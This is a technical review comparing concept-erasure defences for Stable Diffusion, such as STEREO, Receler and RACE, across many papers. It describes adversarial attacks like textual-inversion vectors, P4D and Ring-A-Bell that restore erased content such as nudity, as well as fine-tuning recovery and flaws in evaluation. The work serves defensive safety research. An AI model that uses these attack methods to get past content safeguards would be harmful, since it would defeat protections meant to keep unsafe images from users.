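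Receler is not one of the seven, and Srivatsan and colleagues discuss it only in their review of earlier work. They say that STEREO differs from it in having two stages and an explicit min-max search, and that STEREO protects in white-box settings. The contrast is weaker than they suggest, because Receler also trains against prompts found with the erased model's gradients, and Huang and colleagues tested Receler against P4D, a white-box attack. Without a direct comparison, STEREO's results don't show which method is more robust.

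### The number of prompts and anchors

Two ablations on nudity vary the number of learned prompts and the number of anchors. The attack columns are success rates in percent.

| Learned prompts | Anchors | Ring-A-Bell | CCE | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 4.21 | 46.31 | 11.58 | 30.04 |
| 1 | 200 | 2.46 | 8.42 | 13.09 | 30.04 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.05 | 41.05 | 17.28 | 29.80 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.05 | 32.63 | 16.62 | 29.63 |
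| 2 | 100 | 2.10 | 17.89 | 16.23 | 29.95 |
| 2 | 200 | 2.10 | 4.21 | 15.70 | 30.23 |

In the first row, the word "nudity" replaces the learned prompts, so this version uses none of the first stage. CCE succeeds against it for 46.31% of prompts, compared with 86.31% for ESD. The anchored target therefore accounts for about half of STEREO's advantage over ESD against this attack. Adding the first learned prompt lowers the success rate by another 38 percentage points, and adding the second lowers it by only 4 more.

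Most of the search's benefit comes from that first prompt. Adding the second protects against CCE on four more of the 95 test prompts but raises FID from 13.09 to 15.70. Someone who cared more about image quality could reasonably stop at one. Srivatsan and colleagues describe the effect of using two prompts as a slight FID degradation of 1.2%, but the increase over ESD's 14.49 is 1.2 points, or about 8%. FID is also 4.12 points higher than with no learned prompts.

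That version has a better FID than the original model, 11.58 against 14.13, but its CLIP score is 1.29 lower. Its images may look more like real photographs while matching their prompts less closely, so FID alone is not a reliable measure of preservation.

A single anchor trains the model towards one background. Using 200 anchors instead improves image quality, as Srivatsan and colleagues intended, lowering FID from 17.28 to 15.70. It improves robustness much more, cutting CCE's success rate from 41.05% to 4.21%. With two learned prompts and one anchor, the model is almost as vulnerable as with 200 anchors and no learned prompts, so each component depends heavily on the other.

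One possible reason is that a single background teaches the model a narrow substitution, which an attacker can avoid with a vector that leads to another scene. Varied backgrounds would require the model to remove nudity in many settings. The attack success rate is still falling sharply between 100 and 200 anchors, so using more than 200 might lower it further. Variation between training runs could also account for some of the difference.

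### Damage to related concepts

Across the three concepts, FID rises by an average of 1.99 and the CLIP score falls by 0.81. Srivatsan and colleagues take this as evidence that STEREO largely preserves the model's other abilities. They also show example images of specific concepts that were not erased, including a cassette player from the model with "tench" erased and Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* from the model with Van Gogh's style erased.

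In the MBZUAI article, Nandakumar says that these metrics, particularly FID, miss subtle changes. After "church" is erased, a model will still draw a temple, but a different one than it did before.

Later tests found large changes to other objects. *ActErase* (2026) measured how often a classifier still recognised other objects after each method had erased one. For each of four target objects, STEREO removed the target completely, but the classifier recognised the other objects in only 38.5% to 59.9% of images. With ConceptPrune, which removes selected weights, the range was 64.7% to 72.8%, though it erased some of the targets less thoroughly.

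*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) found even greater damage after erasing "horse". STEREO scored 100 for erasure, but its score on one measure of retained content fell to 20.74, from 71.23 for the original model. ESD scored 80 for erasure and 62.92 on the same measure of retention. The paper attributes the damage to entanglement, meaning that STEREO also suppresses features that often occur with horses. The damage varied between concepts. On another measure of retention, STEREO scored 27 for "horse" and between 64 and 96 for the four other concepts in the study.

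These results are consistent with the original figures. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) reports FIDs for STEREO between 16.25 and 16.71, close to those of Srivatsan and colleagues, and no attack success rate above 16.89%. Everyday captions rarely mention anything closely related to the erased concept, so a model can do well on them even if it has lost much of its ability to generate related concepts. The anchors probably don't prevent this loss because they describe backgrounds. A sentence about a tench in a river may help the model keep generating rivers, but it doesn't train the model to keep generating other fish.

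*SuMa* (2025) also concludes that STEREO withstands CCE but reduces image quality. SuMa focuses on narrow concepts that closely resemble many others, such as "garbage truck", and maps the target's features onto those of a similar concept, so that a garbage truck becomes a semi-trailer truck. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that STEREO is more robust than most methods but significantly worse at preservation.

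Even so, SuMa adopts STEREO's first-stage search, and *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring* suggests adding it to its own method to improve robustness. The search can be reused because it produces a set of prompts that another erasure method can train on, whatever the shortcomings of STEREO's second stage.

### Training time

Running the attack for thousands of steps doesn't make STEREO slow. Srivatsan and colleagues measured the time to erase nudity on one RTX 4090 GPU, averaged over three runs:

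| Method | Preparation (minutes) | Erasure (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | under 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ESD | – | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| STEREO | 34.1 | 7.7 | 41.8 |
| RACE | 41.3 | 71.9 | 113.2 |
| AdvUnlearn, fast version | – | 146.6 | 146.6 |

STEREO takes about as long as ESD because each of its erasures has only 200 steps. If ESD ran for its usual 1,000 steps, 200 steps would take about eight minutes, which is close to the time for STEREO's second stage. At that pace, the two erasures in the first stage would take about 16 minutes, leaving 18 minutes for the 6,000 steps of textual inversion. An inversion step is much faster than an erasure step, partly because it adds noise to a finished picture instead of generating a partly denoised latent.

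Srivatsan and colleagues still list computation time as a limitation, because methods that solve for the new weights directly, such as RECE, finish in under half a minute. They also warn that it may be hard to erase several concepts at once with STEREO while keeping the model robust.

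## How far the robustness claims hold

Receler, RACE and STEREO each train against inputs found by a search, and their developers test the finished models with attacks that run similar searches. A model may resist an attack because its training covered nearly the same inputs, and still fail against a different attack. Comparing each training search with the attacks used in the tests helps in judging the headline results.

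### Training searches and test attacks

Write $\theta$ for the model being erased and $\theta^*$ for the frozen original. Leaving out the averages, the three searches minimise these losses:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Receler:}\quad & \|\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, [e_c; e_{\text{Adv}}], t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, e_c, t)\|^2 \\
\text{RACE:}\quad & \|n - \epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, c+\delta, t)\|^2 \\
\text{STEREO:}\quad & \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, [\hat p; v], t)\|^2
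\end{aligned}$$

Receler's search brings the erased model's noise prediction close to the original model's, as P4D does. RACE's search reduces the error in predicting the noise itself and, like UnlearnDiffAtk, relies on a diffusion model's ability to act as a classifier. STEREO searches by textual inversion, and CCE is textual inversion applied to an erased model.

This pairing is an inference from the formulas, but other researchers have made parts of the same inference. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure* says that STEREO resists CCE because it was trained on embeddings found in the same way. *BARRIER* (2026), which introduces an erasure method without adversarial training, says that low attack success rates are expected for AdvUnlearn and STEREO because they optimise directly against these attacks.

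A shared loss isn't enough to produce robustness, however. The formulas for RACE and STEREO differ only in the input that the search can change. An appendix to *SuMa* notes that UnlearnDiffAtk and CCE also minimise the same function, but UnlearnDiffAtk has to end with existing words, while CCE can use any vector. CCE easily defeats RACE, which would be as well prepared for CCE as for UnlearnDiffAtk if the loss were what mattered. STEREO's search is unbounded and much longer than RACE's, and these differences seem to matter more than the loss.

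### What the match means for each method

Across the seven concepts that Kim and colleagues tested, RACE lowers the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk by an average of 20 percentage points compared with ESD, and that of P4D by 18. The two-point difference is too small to suggest that RACE's results depend on using UnlearnDiffAtk as the test attack.

The most useful evidence on Receler comes from *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure*, which tests a retrained version against both P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk on several concepts. Across Van Gogh's style and four objects, P4D succeeded for 8.4% of prompts on average and UnlearnDiffAtk for 10.0%. On violence, the figures were 89.11% and 86.14%. So where Receler is robust, it resists more than just the attack that resembles its training. But the two attacks are similar, since both use the erased model's gradients to make limited changes to a prompt.

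Ring-A-Bell is a more independent test because it never uses the erased model. Huang and colleagues found that it restored nudity in Receler far less often than P4D did. If Receler had only learned to resist P4D, we would expect Ring-A-Bell to succeed more often. But Ring-A-Bell is also easier to resist because it can't adapt to the erased model.

The match matters most for STEREO. These are the success rates for nudity in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure*, in percent:

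| Erased model | UnlearnDiffAtk | CCE |
|---|---|---|
| RACE | 47.00 | 71.13 |
| AdvUnlearn | 21.13 | 57.75 |
| S-GRACE | 12.68 | 59.86 |
| STEREO | 30.99 | 5.63 |

CCE is the stronger attack on every model except STEREO, which was trained with textual inversion. P4D also succeeds against STEREO for 29.58% of prompts. The 4.21% success rate that Srivatsan and colleagues report for CCE is therefore good evidence that STEREO resists textual inversion, but it underestimates how often the best available attack would succeed.

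The match may not be responsible for the reversed order. *BARRIER* has the same pattern, with success rates of 37.89% for UnlearnDiffAtk and 13.68% for CCE, although its training includes no attack. Some designs may be more vulnerable to changes in wording than to a single new vector. STEREO also resists the unmatched attacks on at least one other concept, Van Gogh's style, which neither P4D nor UnlearnDiffAtk restored in any of 50 prompts.

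None of the attacks in these tests uses the same kind of search as the Concept Pinpoint Eraser's adversarial training. The eraser's search compares keys and values, whereas P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk use noise predictions and Ring-A-Bell uses the text encoder. Even so, for nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds against the eraser 30.28% of the time and P4D 37.32%, close to their success rates against STEREO.

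### CCE against the other robust methods

Srivatsan and colleagues ran CCE on three earlier methods that their developers had designed to withstand attacks. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Nudity | Van Gogh | Tench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 94.73 | 68.00 | 97.20 |
| RACE | 83.15 | 95.60 | 92.60 |
| RECE | 46.31 | 55.20 | 93.60 |
| AdvUnlearn | 66.31 | 51.80 | 91.00 |
| STEREO | 4.21 | 17.00 | 9.78 |

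For tench, the three earlier methods give almost no protection. RACE's score for Van Gogh is higher than the untouched model's, so the untouched model's score is not an upper limit on what an attack can achieve. The vector CCE learned for RACE evidently produced pictures that the style classifier recognised more easily.

Srivatsan and colleagues used separate pictures for training and testing, so STEREO can't merely have memorised the vectors for particular pictures. But the test attack still matches the one used in training, since both search for the same kind of vector by minimising the same loss.

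Other researchers repeated the nudity tests and got similar results. In the later comparison, CCE succeeded somewhat less often against RACE and AdvUnlearn and slightly more often against STEREO, but the gap between STEREO and the other two remained large. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (July 2026) also tested RACE, RECE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO with CCE, UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell. It added paraphrases and prompts for neighbouring concepts, tests that don't resemble any of the training searches.

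### Independent tests of Receler

Most comparisons that include CCE leave out Receler, but *M-ErasureBench* tested Receler against a similar attack. Weng, Liao and their co-authors erased each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used Grounding DINO to detect the erased class in the generated images. The figures are the percentage of images in which it appeared.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
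|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Ring-A-Bell prompts | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Vectors learned on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Vectors learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |

The plain-prompt result is almost identical to the 14.9% that Huang and colleagues found, even though the benchmark uses five prompt templates instead of one. Ring-A-Bell does no better than plain prompts against Receler but much better than them against ESD, so the central claim about adversarial words holds up in another team's tests.

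Learned vectors are far more effective, bringing the erased object back in more than half of the images, although Receler still does much better than the two methods without adversarial training. Receler's own search can also use 16 arbitrary vectors, so a narrow range of inputs doesn't explain the failure. The search may be too short, at 50 steps compared with 1,500 in the benchmark. It also targets the original model's noise predictions, while the benchmark fits each vector to an image that the original model produced.

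*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure* covers a wider range of concepts. The table shows UnlearnDiffAtk's success rates in percent. Asterisks mark figures the researchers measured themselves. They took the rest from earlier papers whose settings they considered the same as their own.

| Erased concept | RACE | Receler | RECE | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 47.00 | 42.25* | 65.49 | 21.13 |
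| Violence | 68.00 | 86.14* | – | – |
| Van Gogh | 4.00 | 0.00* | 64.00* | 2.00 |
| Church | 38.00 | 6.00* | 54.00* | 6.00 |
| Parachute | 38.00 | 36.00* | 40.00* | 14.00 |
| Garbage truck | 4.00* | 2.00* | 12.00* | 2.00 |
| Tench | 14.00* | 6.00* | 10.00* | 8.00 |

Receler does very well on Van Gogh's style and three of the four objects, but about as badly as RACE on parachutes. On violence it does worse than plain ESD, for which Kim and colleagues reported 79%. Huang and colleagues had tested Receler on violence only with Ring-A-Bell. It failed less often in that test than any other method in their table, but it loses that advantage under a white-box attack.

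*M-ErasureBench* and *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure* both introduce new defences, so their developers had a reason to look for weaknesses in older ones. However, *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure* reports that its own defence, S-GRACE, shares the main weakness, vulnerability to learned vectors.

### When generation starts from an existing picture

*M-ErasureBench* also tested generating images from a noisy latent made from an existing picture, which involves no adversarial prompt. Image-editing programs often start from such a latent instead of random noise. The latent still carries information about what was in the picture.

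With an empty prompt, when the original model had done the conversion, the erased object returned in 79.0% of images for Receler, 57.3% for ESD and 95.2% for UCE. When the erased model did the conversion, all three methods failed for more than 92% of images. Receler trains its eraser only on prompts that contain the concept's name, so its training doesn't cover empty prompts. RACE and STEREO also train on versions of the concept's embedding or prompts learned for it. They would probably have the same weakness, but the benchmark doesn't include them.

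In this test, the user already has a picture of the object, so they gain little by getting it back. The result matters more for an image-editing service that relies on erasure to keep a concept out of its output. Weng, Liao and their co-authors propose an extra safeguard that finds where the concept is appearing during generation and replaces that region with fresh noise. This lowers Receler's failure rate from 94.4% to 42.2% in the hardest setting.

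### SuMa's tests and its explanation of STEREO

*SuMa* (2025) by Nguyen, Tran and Pham covers ten narrow concepts: three ImageNet classes, three celebrities, Van Gogh's style, and three characters or individual animals such as Grumpy Cat. The researchers used public code for RACE and AdvUnlearn, and wrote their own version of STEREO. For CCE, they generated 200 images with each learned vector. Each cell gives the percentage success rates of CCE and UnlearnDiffAtk, in that order.

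| Category | RACE | AdvUnlearn | STEREO | SuMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 74 / 17 | 76 / 18 | 5 / 5 | 12 / 8 |
| Celebrities | 78 / 47 | 77 / 52 | 2 / 3 | 9 / 18 |
| Van Gogh | 82 / 6 | 83 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 7 |
| Characters and animals | 95 / 6 | 95 / 3 | 3 / 5 | 17 / 19 |

RACE and AdvUnlearn resist UnlearnDiffAtk in three of the four categories and CCE in none. They are weak against both attacks when the erased concept is a celebrity, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the fine details that distinguish faces. STEREO resists both attacks in all four categories, but its FID is between 26.33 and 28.04, compared with 17.04 for the original model and 17.18 to 22.34 for SuMa.

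The explanation for STEREO's robustness starts with an experiment on five concepts. Nguyen and colleagues used textual inversion to learn many vectors for the same concept in the original model. When they erased one of them with Ablating Concepts, the others also stopped working. The erased vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to the others, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. They then ran textual inversion on the erased model and found new vectors that restored the concept, with a similarity of only 0.3 to 0.4 to the old ones.

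Their hypothesis is that a concept occupies a subspace, meaning all the combinations of several vectors, and that erasing this subspace also erases any vector whose similarity to it is above 0.6. For a new vector $x$ and a matrix $S$ with the collected vectors as its columns, the similarity is

$$\cos\!\big(x,\; S(S^TS)^{-1}S^T x\big)$$

The second term is the part of $x$ that lies within the subspace. Suppose the collected vectors are mutually perpendicular and a new vector has a similarity of 0.35 to each. Its similarity to the subspace is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.35^2} \approx 0.49$ with two collected vectors and $\sqrt{3 \times 0.35^2} \approx 0.61$ with three. Adding a third collected vector can therefore bring the new vector above the threshold, even though it isn't close to any of the three individually.

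The real vectors behaved similarly. Once three had been collected, later vectors had an average similarity above 0.6 to the subspace of those three. When Nguyen and colleagues ran STEREO's second stage on two vectors, CCE's success rate was 85.32%, but with three it fell to 3.21%. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate also dropped, to 1.52%. The explanation fits RACE's failure too, since small shifts around one embedding would cover very little of such a subspace.

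Another experiment in the appendix shows that similarity is only part of the explanation. Nguyen and colleagues computed a single vector with a similarity above 0.6 to each of the three collected ones. Erasing it erased all three, but CCE and UnlearnDiffAtk could still restore the concept, so an erasure can remove every vector found so far and leave others available.

Srivatsan and colleagues needed only one or two vectors to erase nudity with 200 anchors, so three isn't a general requirement either. Their first stage uses negative guidance instead of Ablating Concepts, so the vectors it finds may be more useful.

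### Why STEREO's images are worse in SuMa's tests

*SuMa* attributes STEREO's loss of image quality to pushing the model away from the target instead of mapping the target onto a similar concept. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by replacing the mapping in their own method with pushing. FID rose from 18.64 to 21.96 for the English Springer, a dog breed, and from 17.18 to 20.27 for Van Gogh, while CCE's success rate fell by only two or three percentage points.

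This supports the preference for mapping, but the increase of about 3 in FID is much smaller than STEREO's. For Van Gogh, STEREO raises FID by 11.00 in these tests, from 17.04 to 28.04. Srivatsan and colleagues found a rise of 2.06 for the same concept, from 14.13 to 16.19. Computing FID on 5,000 images could explain the original model's higher score, but it is much less likely to explain an increase five times as large, so the two versions of STEREO probably differ. Nguyen and colleagues say they checked their version against the published results, but they don't explain this gap.

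The evidence that STEREO is robust is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of its trade-off in SuMa's tests. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring* reports the same trade-off for DUO, which trains on pairs of images, one with the unwanted content and one edited to remove it. DUO's training doesn't search for adversarial prompts, yet CCE succeeded only 7% of the time against it on nudity in SuMa's tests. This is further evidence that a model can resist textual inversion without being trained against it. DUO failed on the narrow concepts, where CCE succeeded between 65% and 92% of the time.

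### Why scores from different papers can't be ranked

Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 has the same weights in every paper, so differences in its scores between papers come from the tests. Success rates are in percent.

| Measurement on the untouched model | Srivatsan and colleagues | *Rethinking* | *SuMa* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, plain prompts | 74.73 | 92.25 | – |
| Nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk | 90.27 | 100.00 | – |
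| Van Gogh, UnlearnDiffAtk | 90.00 | 100.00 | 82.00 |
| Van Gogh, CCE | 68.00 | – | 86.00 |
| FID | 14.13 | 14.05 | 17.04 |

The figures two papers report can therefore differ by 10 or 20 percentage points before any erasure, which is more than the difference between many of the methods.

STEREO's measured robustness can depend heavily on the test setup. After STEREO erases nudity from a model, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds on 4.21% of prompts in Srivatsan and colleagues' test and 30.99% in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure*. Srivatsan and colleagues used 95 prompts and counted only four explicit labels, while the later test used 142 prompts and counted any body part that NudeNet detected with a score of at least 0.45. The attack could use five tokens in both tests.

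The looser rule probably accounts for part of the increase. It would explain why the untouched model scores higher on plain prompts in the later test, even though Srivatsan and colleagues had selected the more explicit prompts. A fault in the retrained STEREO is probably not the main cause, because the other methods also score higher. ESD rises from 43.15% to 80%, RACE from 30.68% to 47%, and AdvUnlearn from 3.40% to 21.13%. All three higher figures come from earlier papers.

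But a looser rule should also have raised the CCE scores. Instead, RACE's fell from 83.15% to 71.13% and AdvUnlearn's from 66.31% to 57.75%, while STEREO's hardly changed. UnlearnDiffAtk may have run with different settings, or the 142 prompts may be easier for it to alter, but the published details aren't enough to tell.

Even a single column can be hard to interpret, because the number of prompts may vary between methods. Some of the UnlearnDiffAtk rates that Srivatsan and colleagues report can't come from 95 prompts. RACE's 30.68%, for example, fits 27 successes out of 88.

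The Concept Pinpoint Eraser's score also changed between papers. Lee and colleagues found that UnlearnDiffAtk restored Van Gogh's style on none of 50 prompts, while the later comparison found that it succeeded on six (12%). A difference in the test is a less likely cause here, because both papers report the same 64% success rate against RECE. Retraining the eraser or randomness in the attack could explain the change.

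Some comparisons are also unreliable because they combine new measurements with copied figures. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure* reports that Receler produces nudity for 26.76% of plain prompts but only 1.10% of Ring-A-Bell prompts. The researchers measured the first figure on their own 142 prompts and copied the second from Huang and colleagues, who used different prompts, so the drop doesn't show that the attack makes the model safer. The 25.33% average they give for Receler includes both figures. For STEREO, they measured the attack success rates on a model they retrained but copied the FID from the original paper, so the two columns describe different models.

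The AdvUnlearn and STEREO scores in *BARRIER* match those of Srivatsan and colleagues to the second decimal place. They almost certainly come from the same runs, so they aren't a second measurement that confirms the original result.

Results also depend on the starting weights. RACE starts from an ESD model, so a new test of RACE depends on how well that model was trained. *SuMa* repeated its tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and most scores changed by only a few percentage points, but CCE's success rate against AdvUnlearn with David Beckham erased fell from 91% to 69%.

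### Recovery by fine-tuning

All these attacks change the erased model's inputs and leave its weights fixed, but someone who has the weights can also train them further. According to *M-ErasureBench*, *The Illusion of Unlearning* (George et al., 2025) showed that fine-tuning an erased model on a few samples can revive the concept. *M-ErasureBench* concludes that current methods mainly disrupt the link between text and images and don't fully remove the concept.

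None of the tests above measures this kind of recovery for Receler, RACE or STEREO. Their min-max training searches over prompts, not changes to the weights, so there is no particular reason to expect them to resist it. STEREO's final erasure takes only 200 training steps, so a similar amount of training might undo it, but that would have to be tested. Resistance to retraining matters little for Receler and the Concept Pinpoint Eraser, since anyone with the weights can remove the added modules.

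### The case for judging erasure on a hosted service

Defenders of these methods can reply that users of a hosted service can't fine-tune the model or submit vectors, and Weng, Liao and their co-authors write that white-box access is rarely realistic. CCE's high success rates are then a poor measure of the risk, and paraphrases and Ring-A-Bell are more relevant tests.

On those tests, the robust methods look much better for some concepts. Ring-A-Bell almost never restores nudity in models erased with Receler or the Concept Pinpoint Eraser, and with STEREO it restores nudity for 2.10% or 7.75% of prompts, depending on the paper. But the reply doesn't hold for violence, which Ring-A-Bell restores for most prompts with both Receler and RACE.

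Attackers can also develop attacks outside a service if it runs an erased version of a public model. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk produce ordinary text, so if a company releases the same erased model that it hosts, a prompt found on the released copy should work on the service too. If the company keeps the erased version private, an attacker can still experiment on the public original, but the results may not carry over. In *M-ErasureBench*, vectors learned on the original model restored objects in 41.2% of images with ESD and 12.4% with Receler, slightly less often than plain prompts did. When the researchers slightly altered the example pictures before learning the vectors, the figure for ESD rose to 74.0%, while Receler's increased only marginally.
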